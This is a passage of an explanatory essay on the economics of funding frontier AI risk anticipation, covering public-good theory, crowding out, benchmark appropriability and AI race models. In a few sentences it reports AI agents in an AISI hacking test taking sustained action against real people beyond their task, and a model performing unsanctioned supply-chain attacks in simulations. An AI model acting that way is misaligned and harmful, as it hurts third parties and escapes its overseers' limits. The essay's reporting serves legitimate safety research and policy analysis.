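# Who pays for anticipating frontier AI risks, and why markets underprovide it

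## What anticipating AI risks involves and why it counts as a public good

Anticipating the risks of advanced AI means finding out what AI systems might do wrong, or might help people to do wrong, before the harm becomes common. This anticipatory work has four parts. Evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Forecasting estimates how likely future abilities, uses and harms are by given dates. Incident tracking collects and classifies reports of harm and near-harm. Horizon scanning looks for early signs of risks that nobody is yet measuring. All of this work costs money, and much of what it produces is useful to people who did not help pay for it.

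The systems at issue come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 define these developers using the same thresholds, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including later modifications, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer is one whose revenues, together with those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes California's thresholds as a way to cover the largest companies while sparing smaller ones. Training compute is a rough proxy, though, because it excludes the computing a model does when it answers. Developers can now also improve a model by letting it compute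 for longer at that stage, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit.

### The four activities in practice

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) evaluated Kimi K3, then the newest model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot was about to release the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let anyone download and run it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rests mainly on two tests. In ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, models try to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, better than any earlier open-weight model, but never ran code of its own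 choosing on the target. The strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The other test was a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The two institutes published these results online for free a week after the model came out. AISI's related study of open-weight models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, identifies researchers, policymakers and network defenders as the people who want such numbers.

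The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel that answers questions about AI in successive waves. In the wave published as *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction) estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and the chance that AI directly causes one. They also predicted financial losses from cybercrime and the date when a major government will restrict the release of a model. These last two predictions can eventually be checked against events, but a small probability of mass death is much harder to score, which limits how far anyone can check the forecasts that matter most. Bengio and colleagues drew on the institute's research for their account of where AI may go.

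In August 2026, AISI contributed to incident tracking by reporting that AI agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It paused its riskiest tests, and its staff published the changes they had made, from tighter limits on internet access to live monitoring, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), hoping that others doing similar work could use them. Anthropic and OpenAI had also published incidents of their own, and all three organisations did so at some embarrassment to themselves. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test based on the behaviour in those incidents, with other language models simulating the surroundings so that no real people could be harmed. OpenAI's new model made unsanctioned attacks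 more often than two of its predecessors.

Horizon scanning is an older practice, common in public health. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) defines it as a method for identifying early signals of change, including both opportunities and threats. The Alan Turing Institute's security centre recently applied it to AI, mapping the likely next directions of frontier AI for the British government. According to Horton (2026), in *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*, the centre's researchers expect breakthroughs to come from hybrid systems and specialised models as well as from scale, and want officials to prepare for that. Scenario-writing is a related practice. The British Government Office for Science wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* with AISI and the science ministry as a common starting point for planning across departments.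 The report says its scenarios are not predictions, so nobody can judge them right or wrong in 2030 as they could a forecast.

### What anticipatory work leaves out

"AI safety" covers much more than anticipating risks. Bengio and colleagues divide AI risk management into identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, mitigating them, and governing the whole process. Forecasting and scenario planning fall under identification, model tests under analysis, and incident reporting under governance. Anticipatory work does not include mitigation, such as vetting users, restricting access, filtering model outputs, and training models to refuse requests.

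The distinction between finding risks and reducing them matters because most published totals for safety spending combine the two. A company may spend heavily on making its model refuse dangerous requests and very little on testing whether the refusals hold, and a single figure for "safety" would hide the difference. The two can also be hard to separate inside a company, because the people who attack a model to find its weaknesses (a "red team") may spend the following week helping to repair them, on the same salary and in the same budget.

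### Rivalry, excludability and free-riding

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable if its owner can shut out people who do not pay. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner institutions, set out the combinations with international examples. An oil reserve is a private good, both rivalrous and excludable. A satellite network is a club good: many can share it without using it up, but the operator can keep outsiders off. A stable climate is a public good, since one country's enjoyment takes nothing from another's and no country can be cut off from it. (The remaining case, rivalrous but open to all, covers ocean fish stocks.)

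Externalities and free-riding explain why public goods cause trouble. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. If a hospital reads the Kimi K3 results and repairs its network in time, it gains from an arrangement it had no part in. Free-riding means benefiting from work that others pay for while contributing less than one's share. The hospital can hardly be blamed for free-riding, but a rival developer that waits for others to invent the tests is doing the same thing with more at stake.

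The inputs to anticipatory work are private goods, but its output is often a public good. Blomquist and colleagues note that computing power, research money and skilled people are all rivalrous and excludable, while the knowledge they produce often is neither. An engineer who spends a month writing test questions cannot use that month for other work, but any number of people can read the results.

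Those who produce findings about AI risks can often choose whether to publish them. AISI measured the gap between open and closed models internally through most of 2025, but published its first analysis only in mid-2026. In *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, forecasters defending their field refer to work whose details they cannot share publicly. A finding is a public good if anyone can read it online, a club good if only subscribers or allied governments can, and a private good if one holder keeps it.

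| Activity | Openly shared: a public good | Kept back: a private or club good | Loses value if published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Published benchmarks, methods and results | Unpublished tests; a developer's internal results | Test questions still in use; working attack details |
| Forecasting | Forecasts and scores open to all | Forecasts sold to clients | The commercial edge of a client's forecast |
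| Incident tracking | Incident records and the lessons drawn from them | Near-misses that no outsider saw | Details of a weakness before its repair |
| Horizon scanning | Public scans and scenarios | Classified or company-internal assessments | Specific routes to misuse that nobody has yet tried |

The last column suggests that some useful work should not be public, and test questions are the clearest case. Models learn from text gathered across the internet, so a question that appears online may end up in the training data of the next model, which can then recall the answer without having the ability being tested. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a single question's power to tell leading models apart as φ(θ − c) × (1 − z), where θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best current models. φ peaks where θ and c are equal, because a question that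 every model passes, or every model fails, does not distinguish between them. The term z measures how far the question has leaked or developers have tuned their systems to it, from 0 to 1, where even a well-designed question can no longer tell models apart.

Publishing a test makes it less useful, so a benchmark is less purely non-rivalrous than it looks. Esposito and Zhang still treat it as a public good, but one that needs constant renewal. In their model, publishing live questions lowers a benchmark's validity, while publishing the procedure (who wrote the questions, how they checked for leaks, and who governs the benchmark) raises it by making the producer accountable. Documented cases involving GPT-4 and Llama 2 support the claim about leakage. The model assumes the claim about accountability, so it cannot serve as evidence that open procedures work. Their data on the scarcity of good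 question-writers come from micro1, a company that supplies such experts to the AI industry and has an obvious interest in the answer. Still, their suggestion to keep current questions private and publish nearly everything else is sensible.

Anticipatory work is therefore partly private and partly public. The public part, which consists of shared benchmarks and methods, incident records, and open forecasts and scans, is the most likely to be undersupplied. A company has reason to commission a private forecast because it gets most of the benefit itself, but nobody has a comparable reason to maintain an incident database for the whole industry.

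### The case for market failure

Bengio and colleagues write that many of the harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less reason to spend on preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. They give the example of a system that people use to make non-consensual intimate imagery. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product. Competition makes the problem worse, they argue, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one.

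In the Oxford paper, Blomquist and colleagues argue that a company that takes a safety measure pays the whole cost but cannot capture the whole benefit, so each company has some reason to hold back and rely on the efforts of others. They extend the argument to research institutions and to states, which may fear that a rival will spend the same money on offensive capabilities.

The two arguments are similar, but they describe different failures with different remedies. If developers escape the cost of the harm they cause, a court or an insurer can make them bear it, which gives them a reason to test their own models properly. This does much less to encourage a developer to fund a shared benchmark, which would lower its own damages but also those of competitors that paid nothing. Both works concern AI safety as a whole and claim only that markets "may" fall short. They rely on theory and on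 analogies with climate and public health, and neither measures the shortfall.

Some public goods get supplied because one actor has enough at stake to provide them whatever others do. Blomquist and colleagues call such an actor a "privileged group", a term they take from the economist Mancur Olson. A large state that fears for its own power grid may fund hacking tests for that reason alone, and everyone else gains if it publishes the results. Public goods also differ in how contributions combine. Some need the sum of many efforts, some are only as strong as the weakest contributor, and some need a single breakthrough that everyone can then copy. Incident tracking looks like the first kind, since a database that lacks half the industry's reports will miss patterns, whereas one laboratory can invent a better testing method for all.

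Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that calling safety a public good could make it everyone's responsibility and so take political pressure off the few companies and states that create most of the risk. Companies that expect to give their findings away may also look for fewer of them. And safety research cannot always be separated from research that makes models more capable. The paper lists testing protocols as separable, but evaluations that need sophisticated AI reasoning as entangled. The concern about responsibility bears most directly on funding, but developers can still be charged for an incident database even if it is a public good.

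### The possible payers

Developers are the obvious candidates to anticipate frontier AI risks because they have the models, the staff and a reputation to protect. They also know how their systems performed on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues observe that much of this information never reaches outsiders.

AI providers' customers could pay for safety indirectly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build on an AI system and bear some of the costs when it misbehaves, so they will pay the provider more for a safer one. In the model, competition among those businesses generally raises the provider's investment in safety. The mechanism is plausible, but it covers only costs that fall on the customer. It does not cover the losses of a stranger whose data a hacker steals with the AI system's help.

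Insurers benefit from fewer claims, but any one insurer that funded research would share the gains with its competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) offers a way around this. It argues that a law requiring developers to insure through a mutual, which they own together, or through a joint body of insurers would in effect require them to join a common research venture whose product is close to a public good. Public grants would still be essential.

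Governments already pay for tests. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI examines leading systems before and after release, and companies use the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Some of the benefit of this public spending therefore goes directly to developers. Philanthropists fund work that has no customer, such as the expert forecasting panel. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a two-year grant of just over $1 million to help create it.

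## Economic theory: why voluntary payers supply too little

Developers, their customers, insurers, governments and philanthropists all benefit from work to anticipate frontier AI risks, but each receives only part of its value. Economic theory predicts that if they each decide alone how much to spend, they will fund some of this work, but too little. It also predicts that a modest grant from another payer may not fix the shortage.

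### Samuelson's condition and the single payer's rule

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the modern test for the right amount of a public good in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), which he later described as a mathematical version of a theory that went back to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. The test uses marginal benefit, the value of one more unit. Because a public good is not rivalrous, everyone's marginal benefits have to be added together. Supply is efficient when

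MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC,

where MC is the marginal cost, the cost of producing that one extra unit. A payer who looks only to its own interest stops sooner, where its own marginal benefit equals marginal cost.

For ordinary goods, the two rules give the same result. James Buchanan's chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods* uses the example of a person's bread. Everyone else values that bread at zero, so adding their marginal benefits to the sum changes nothing, and the market already produces the right amount.

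An example with invented numbers shows how much the rules can differ for a public good. Five developers can pay for shared testing of AI models. If total spending is G million dollars, society gains 100 ln G million dollars, where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula makes sense only above $1 million, where the logarithm is positive. Each extra million adds less benefit, so going from $8 million to $16 million is worth as much as going from $50 million to $100 million. Each developer captures 8 percent of the benefit, for example through fewer accidents and more trusting customers, and the rest of society gets the other 60 percent.

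When the five developers' total spending on testing is G, one more dollar brings society 100/G dollars and each developer 8/G dollars. A developer deciding alone will pay for another dollar of testing only while 8/G is above 1. Because each developer benefits from the testing the others have bought, all five stop once their combined spending reaches 8. If they could bind themselves to act as one, they would count their joint benefit of 40/G and spend 40. Samuelson's condition includes the benefit to everyone in society, so the efficient total is 100, where 100/G equals 1.

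| Who decides | Marginal benefit counted | Total spending ($ million) | Society's benefit minus cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer alone | 8/G | 8 | 200 |
| Five developers acting as one | 40/G | 40 | 329 |
| A planner who counts everyone | 100/G | 100 | 361 |

Ending free-riding among the developers raises spending from 8 million to 40 million. This closes only a third of the gap in spending but four-fifths of the gap in net benefit, because the first millions do the most good. Raising spending from 40 million to 100 million requires someone to pay on behalf of outsiders, which an industry body has no reason of its own to do.

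Even an agreement to spend $40 million in total would be fragile. If each of the five developers pays $8 million, each gets a net benefit of $21.5 million, compared with $15 million when they choose separately and split the cost evenly. But a developer that withholds its share while the other four pay gets $27.7 million, because it saves $8 million and loses only $1.8 million of benefit. All five have this incentive, so the agreement needs a way to make members pay.

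The example does not settle who pays the $8 million, because the five developers are identical. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that when payers differ, and benefits and costs have this general shape, the payer with the highest ratio of benefit to cost normally pays for everything. If one developer captured 12 percent of the benefit, it would spend $12 million and the others would spend nothing. A government that cared only about the 60 percent going to the rest of society would spend $60 million, and all five developers would stop paying. The total would still fall short of $100 million, because this government ignores the developers' share of the benefit.

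Varian finds that when payers contribute one after another, and later ones can see what earlier ones gave, the total is never higher than when they all contribute at once, and may be lower. Suppose the developer with the 12 percent share moves first and visibly spends nothing. The others then pay 8 between them, and the first developer benefits without paying, which it prefers to paying 12 itself. A company that announces early that it will rely on other people's tests may be doing this.

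*Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* (Bergstrom, 1993) points out that Samuelson's condition makes the simplifying assumption that taxes do not distort what people do. If raising a dollar of tax cost society $1.25 in all, the best publicly funded total in the example would be 80, which is still ten times what the developers choose by themselves.

### What a public grant adds

Suppose a government now gives $5 million to the shared testing. The developers still want a total of $8 million, so they cut their own spending from $8 million to $3 million, and there is no more testing than before. Economists call it crowding out when one payer contributes less because another has stepped in. A grant of $20 million does increase testing. But it is well above the total at which any developer would want to add more, so the developers contribute nothing, and the government has spent $20 million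 to get an extra $12 million of testing.

The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) show that, in general, public money does not change total funding while private payers still contribute. It raises the total only once private giving has fallen to zero. In the example, a grant adds only the amount by which it exceeds 8, so reaching a total of 100 takes a grant of 100.

This result is what economists call a neutrality theorem. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, modelled people with different incomes and tastes who each divide their income between private goods and a single public good. For any given total of the public good, each person has one level of private spending at which another dollar is worth as much to them spent privately as contributed, and they contribute the rest of their income. Adding up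 everyone's budgets leaves only the sum of their incomes in the equations, so the total supply depends on the contributors' combined income and not on how it is divided among them. If a tax takes a dollar from one contributor and gives it to another, the first contributes a dollar less, the second contributes a dollar more, and everyone's private spending stays the same.

Warr's proof requires that everyone affected was already contributing and that nobody loses more than they were giving. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that a transfer large enough to exceed those limits changes who contributes, and then the total changes. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists other surprising results from the 1986 paper, including that a lump-sum tax on givers, spent on the thing they were giving to, completely displaces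 their gifts, and that making incomes more equal can reduce the supply of a public good.

Neutrality can also hold across several public goods if some contributors link them by paying for more than one. Cornes and Itaya proved this, according to *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of this literature by Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020). For example, a developer might pay only for evaluation, a government only for forecasting, and a foundation for both. If money moves from the developer to the government, the developer cuts its evaluation budget and the government raises its forecasting budget. The foundation then shifts money from forecasting to evaluation until both totals return to their original levels.

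Real funders are unlikely to behave so neatly, and economists have long doubted the neutrality results. Faias and colleagues quote Boadway and Keen, who called the results "apparently implausible", and go through the conditions under which they fail. If a government taxes people who give nothing and passes the money to people who contribute, the contributors are richer and will usually give more. The worked example doesn't show this effect because its developers want the same amount of testing however rich they are. A government that buys up the inputs to a public good can also change the prices of other things, and so change how people spend. That could easily happen with evaluation, where experts are scarce. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* adds that the theorem holds only if contributors ignore their own effect on the prices of private goods, which is a safer assumption about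 households than about very large buyers.

Not all of these complications strengthen the case for grants. *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* models contributors who do not know one another's incomes. In that model, a dollar of public money can displace less than, exactly, or more than a dollar of private money.

The best-known reply, *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990), argues that people give partly because of social pressure, guilt, sympathy or a "warm glow" from giving. Someone else's gift doesn't satisfy these motives, so people don't reduce their own giving by the full amount that others contribute. For a company, the equivalent of warm glow might be good publicity. Suppose each developer in the example gains an extra 0.4 ln g from contributing g million dollars, on top of its share of the common benefit. Each now gives $2 million, for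 a total of $10 million. A grant of $5 million cuts private giving to $6.5 million and raises the total to $11.5 million, so 30 percent of the grant adds to total funding. After a grant of $20 million, the developers still give about $3 million between them. Warm glow therefore weakens crowding out but does little about the original shortage, since it raises the total without a grant only from $8 million to $10 million, still far short of $100 million.

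Field studies of charitable giving mostly find that crowding out is well short of complete. That fits Andreoni's warm-glow account, although Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie found only a weak warm glow when they tested it in the laboratory. These studies examined charitable donors rather than AI companies setting testing budgets, so the rate of crowding out for anticipatory work is unknown.

One fairly safe lesson from the theory is that governments and foundations should fund work that no company pays for, because there is no company spending to crowd out. If no company pays for an incident database, for example, the full amount of a grant to one is additional. A grant for testing that developers already do for their own reasons runs the greatest risk of replacing money they would have spent anyway.

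Unlike a straight grant, a subsidy rewards a developer for contributing more. If the government paid a fraction s of every contribution, a developer would continue until 8/G = 1 − s. The total would be 16 at s = 0.5 and 100 at s = 0.92. In both cases the developers would still pay 8 between them, whereas with a straight grant of 100 they would pay nothing. *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* describes a case in which the subsidy has no effect, because the government pays for it out of money it would otherwise have spent on the same testing, and the developers know this. A contribution of one dollar then costs the developer only 1 − s, but it also adds only 1 − s to the total, because the government spends s less itself. Each dollar added to the total still costs the developer a dollar, so nobody changes their behaviour.

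Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, compare three models and find that payers undo the subsidy in two of them. In the third, a higher subsidy rate always raises supply, provided that people want more of both public and private goods as they get richer. To have a good chance of working, a matching scheme for AI testing would need tax revenue separate from the budget of the public institute that does the testing.

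### Sums, best efforts and weakest links

The analysis so far has counted every dollar equally, whoever spent it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described the two other ways of combining contributions. The smallest contribution determines the supply of a weakest-link good, and the largest determines the supply of a best-shot good. Varian illustrates these cases with a city's defences. If the strength of a single wall depends on the builders' combined efforts, the sum matters. If the wall varies in height and attackers go for the lowest point, only that point matters. If there are several walls and one of them is high enough, the others are irrelevant.

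The worked example has a different answer under each rule. In the table, G is the five developers' total, largest or smallest contribution, depending on the rule, and all amounts are in millions of dollars.

| What counts | Developers choosing separately | Five acting as one | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | 8 in total | 40 in total | 100 in total |
| Best single effort | One developer spends 8 | One effort of 40 | One effort of 100 |
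| Weakest effort | Anything up to 8 each | 8 each | 20 each |

A best-effort good has the same shortfall as a good that depends on the sum of contributions, but one payer bears the whole cost and the other four benefit for free. Each would rather be one of the four. They may all wait for a volunteer, or several may start at once and duplicate one another's work.

With a weakest-effort good, a developer that spends less than the others lowers the level for itself too, so it has good reason to match them. But no developer gains by spending more than the rest, so the group can get stuck at a low level if each expects little of the others. At best, the five spend 8 each without any agreement, which is what they would have agreed on. The developers no longer free-ride on each other, but they still ignore the benefit to outsiders, so they stop at 8 each when 20 each would be best for society.

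In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) therefore expect the least free-riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods, and their laboratory experiments supported this. But Varian shows that the payer most willing to contribute sets the level when efforts add up, while the least willing sets it with weakest-link goods. In the weakest-link case, one developer that captures only 3 percent of the benefit would hold all five developers to 3 each.

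Anticipatory work falls under more than one rule. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, applied a similar classification by the economist Scott Barrett to AI. It put technical safety work under "single best effort", alongside asteroid defence, as something one country might well pay for alone. But the group imagined governments in charge of building superintelligent AI, which has not been the case so far, and it considered solving safety problems as well as finding them. The four activities are easier to classify one at a time, and most combine more than one rule.

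Incident tracking comes closest to a sum, but the reports are not interchangeable. If only one company has seen a rare near-miss and does not report it, a thousand reports of familiar faults from its competitors will not make up for the omission. Running the database is closer to a best effort, because one well-kept database can serve everyone. A common format for reports belongs to another of Barrett's categories, coordination, where the benefit comes from everyone doing the same thing. This is probably the easiest part to get, because agreeing on a format is cheap and nobody gains by using a different one.

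For its funders, a forecast is a best-effort good, because once someone has published a good estimate of when models will reach some ability, a second, worse one adds little. Within a forecasting project, by contrast, each forecaster adds something, because the organisers combine many people's judgements. The public-good problem arises among the project's potential funders, each of whom would prefer that another pay.

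Designing an evaluation is also a best-effort case, but running it becomes a weakest-link case if an attacker can pick whichever model will help most. The public's protection then depends heavily on the model whose developer tested least, and excellent testing elsewhere does not make that model safer. This weakens voluntary arrangements, since the company with the least interest in testing is also the least likely to join one. Releasing a model's weights openly makes the problem worse, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model if a later test reveals a danger.

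In horizon scanning, one early discovery may be enough, but nobody knows in advance who will make it. If each of five independent teams has a 20 percent chance of spotting a new threat, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will. Duplication, which wastes money on a test suite, is useful here as long as the teams look in different places. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, describe such in-between cases as "better shot" and "weaker link" goods, for which the largest or smallest contributions, respectively, matter most but the others still count.

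The way efforts combine also affects the remedy. Varian shows that where efforts add up, a court can get the right result by charging the losses to whichever party could have prevented them most cheaply. Where only the weakest effort counts, making one party liable for everything is generally not enough, and the court has to set a standard of care that each party must meet. In the example, the standard would be $20 million of testing per developer.

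These classifications rest on reasoning about how each activity works. They would be better supported if someone had measured how much a second test suite or a hundredth incident report adds.

### Appropriability and *The Benchmark Ceiling*

Each developer's 8 percent in the worked example is its appropriability: the share of a good's total value that whoever pays for it can capture. Esposito and Zhang make this the centre of their economic argument about AI benchmarks. They write the social value of a benchmark as V(B), where B is its validity, or how well its scores reflect real differences between models. Investing an amount I in the benchmark costs C(I) and raises B. A planner who counts everyone's benefit chooses I to maximise V(B) − C(I), and so keeps investing until

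V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I).

On the left is the value to society of the extra validity that a little more investment buys, and on the right is its cost. A private producer receives only a fraction α of the value. It maximises αV(B) − C(I) and stops at

αV′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I).

Proposition 4 in Esposito and Zhang's paper states that the private producer invests less than the social optimum whenever α is below 1. In the worked example, α is 0.08 for a developer acting alone and 0.4 for all five together. The social optimum satisfies 100/G = 1, while the developer acting alone chooses G so that 8/G = 1. Esposito and Zhang model only one producer, so they account for benefits that go to others but not for free-riding, where each possible payer waits for another to pay. Their result is conservative because free-riding would usually add to the shortage.

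The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the assumptions. Esposito and Zhang assume that better benchmarks are always worth something but each improvement is worth less than the last, that costs rise at an increasing rate, that more investment always raises validity, and that α lies strictly between 0 and 1. The last assumption is easy to accept for a published benchmark, but the distance between α and 1 is what matters in practice.

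Proposition 4 holds whether the shortfall is large or small. If α were 0.9, the private producer in the example would spend 90 when the socially optimal amount is 100, and the loss in net benefit would be about $0.5 million. With α at 0.08, the loss is $161 million. Only the larger loss would justify a new public programme. Esposito and Zhang list the actual value of α, and whether it differs between kinds of evaluation, among the open questions.

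They also claim that the problem gets worse as models improve. They argue that valid tests become more valuable as people use AI for more important things, but also more expensive, because the questions have to get harder to keep pace with the best models. They assume that the cost of writing a question rises ever more steeply with its difficulty. Private producers still collect only a fraction of the benefit.

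This is plausible, but Esposito and Zhang argue it in words and do not derive it from Proposition 4. In the worked example, higher stakes widen the gap between private and social choices, but a higher price of testing does not. If the stakes double, so that society gains 200 ln G, separate developers spend $16 million, the optimum is $200 million, and the loss from underinvestment doubles to $321 million. If the price of testing doubles instead, developers still spend $8 million, the optimum is still $100 million, and the loss from underinvestment stays at $161 million. Everyone is worse off because each sum buys half as much testing. Other benefit curves would give other answers, and a rise in α could shrink the gap, for example if customers began to insist on evidence from independent tests and to pay for it.

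The paper's data concern the cost of expertise. Esposito and Zhang report on more than a thousand professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who do AI training and evaluation work through micro1. On average, they earn 15 to 25 percent more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. The premium is about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after controlling for field, credentials and experience. These figures support the assumption that harder questions cost more to write. They do not measure α, because an expert's pay for writing a question does not show how much of the question's value the benchmark's owner can keep.

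The main problem may be which kinds of benchmarks get funded, rather than how little is spent on them. In an extension of their model, Esposito and Zhang let companies put effort into influencing which questions a benchmark includes. The more that sales, regulation or reputation depend on the scores, the more a company gains by steering the benchmark towards things its own models do well. The market can then produce both too few independent tests and too many flattering ones. Total spending on benchmarks could look adequate even while tests that reveal a model's dangers to outsiders remained scarce.

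## Economic theory: what competition between AI developers changes

The five developers in the worked example spend too little on testing because each captures only 8 percent of the benefit, but the example leaves out competition between them. Real developers compete for customers, staff and computing power. Resources a company puts into testing can't go into improving its products, so testing can shrink its lead as well as cost it money.

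In the example, suppose each dollar a developer spends on testing also loses it a dollar of business to the other four. A developer deciding alone then stops spending where 8/G equals 2 instead of 1. Total spending falls from $8 million to $4 million, and society's net benefit falls from $200 million to $135 million. The five acting as one would still spend $40 million, because any business one of them loses goes to the others. For the same reason, a rule that made all five test equally would cost none of them any business.

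Bad findings can also be expensive. Suppose a $1 million test has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a fault that delays a release by a month, and the delay would cost the developer $30 million. The expected cost of the test is then $4 million. The developer may still want to find the fault early if it would have to pay for the resulting harm, but it has a reason not to look if it expects the harm to fall on strangers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, concludes that without some legal protection, developers, evaluators and governments may also have strong reasons to suppress information about a risk that has no remedy yet.

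### Racing to be first

Most models of this rivalry descend from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which was published as a journal article in 2016. In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it does not care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

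Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it wins one time in n, and when it does, the chance of disaster is higher by ε. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ/(en),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose s = 1/2 and five teams choose s = 1/5, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. With e at 0.5, two teams would take full precautions.

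If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weaker teams take fewer precautions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports this with evidence from human players. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also based their choices on what their opponent had just done. The players were not running companies, but the result makes it less likely that the pattern is only a product of the mathematics.

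*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays its arrival. Being first is enormously valuable, while a catastrophe hurts every firm, including those that lost the race or stayed out of it.

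In equilibrium, where no firm can do better by changing its own choice, firms with more rivals put a larger share of their resources into speed. If more firms divide the same total resources, the industry therefore moves faster, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. Once the number of firms passes a critical point, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

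Some invented numbers show how that can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, a catastrophe costs every firm 200, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent. Building AGI then has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. A firm with a one in ten chance of winning expects 0.1 × 60 − 80 = −74 if it races. If it drops out, the others carry on and the danger stays the same, it expects −80, so it races. If leaving would cut the chance of catastrophe by more than three percentage points, the firm would do better to leave.

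The critical number of firms also determines whether extra resources make AGI safer. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because they can do more safety work while also developing AGI faster, but above the critical number it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when there are few firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda favours combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

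Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that two other policies can help in some circumstances. One is to give firms a way to commit credibly to going slower, since rivals should then slow down too. The other is a cautious public AGI project, which would offer a safer route and encourage private firms to take more care. The model may also explain why executives racing to build AGI ask for regulation, because a rule that binds every firm relieves each one of the pressure to keep up.

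*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which models the pricing of computing power, finds that subsidies for careful developers do not reliably promote safety when those developers are only slightly more careful than their competitors.

All these results depend on the assumption that there is a trade-off between speed and safety. That assumption is reasonable for a month of testing before release, but less so for work that makes an AI model both safer and more useful. None of the economic models measures how large the trade-off is.

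### How much of the danger comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons why a developer moves faster than the industry would collectively choose. The developer bears only part of the danger its speed creates (an externality). It also hopes to win commercial leadership, a prize that someone will win however fast the industry moves.

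Gan follows competing AI companies, or labs, from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all of them. Delay gives safety research more time, and a lab accepts another month of it only if the month cuts the total danger by enough. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint value, the required cut is r, the monthly discount rate, because the only cost of delay is that profits arrive later. For one of N racing labs it is

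Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

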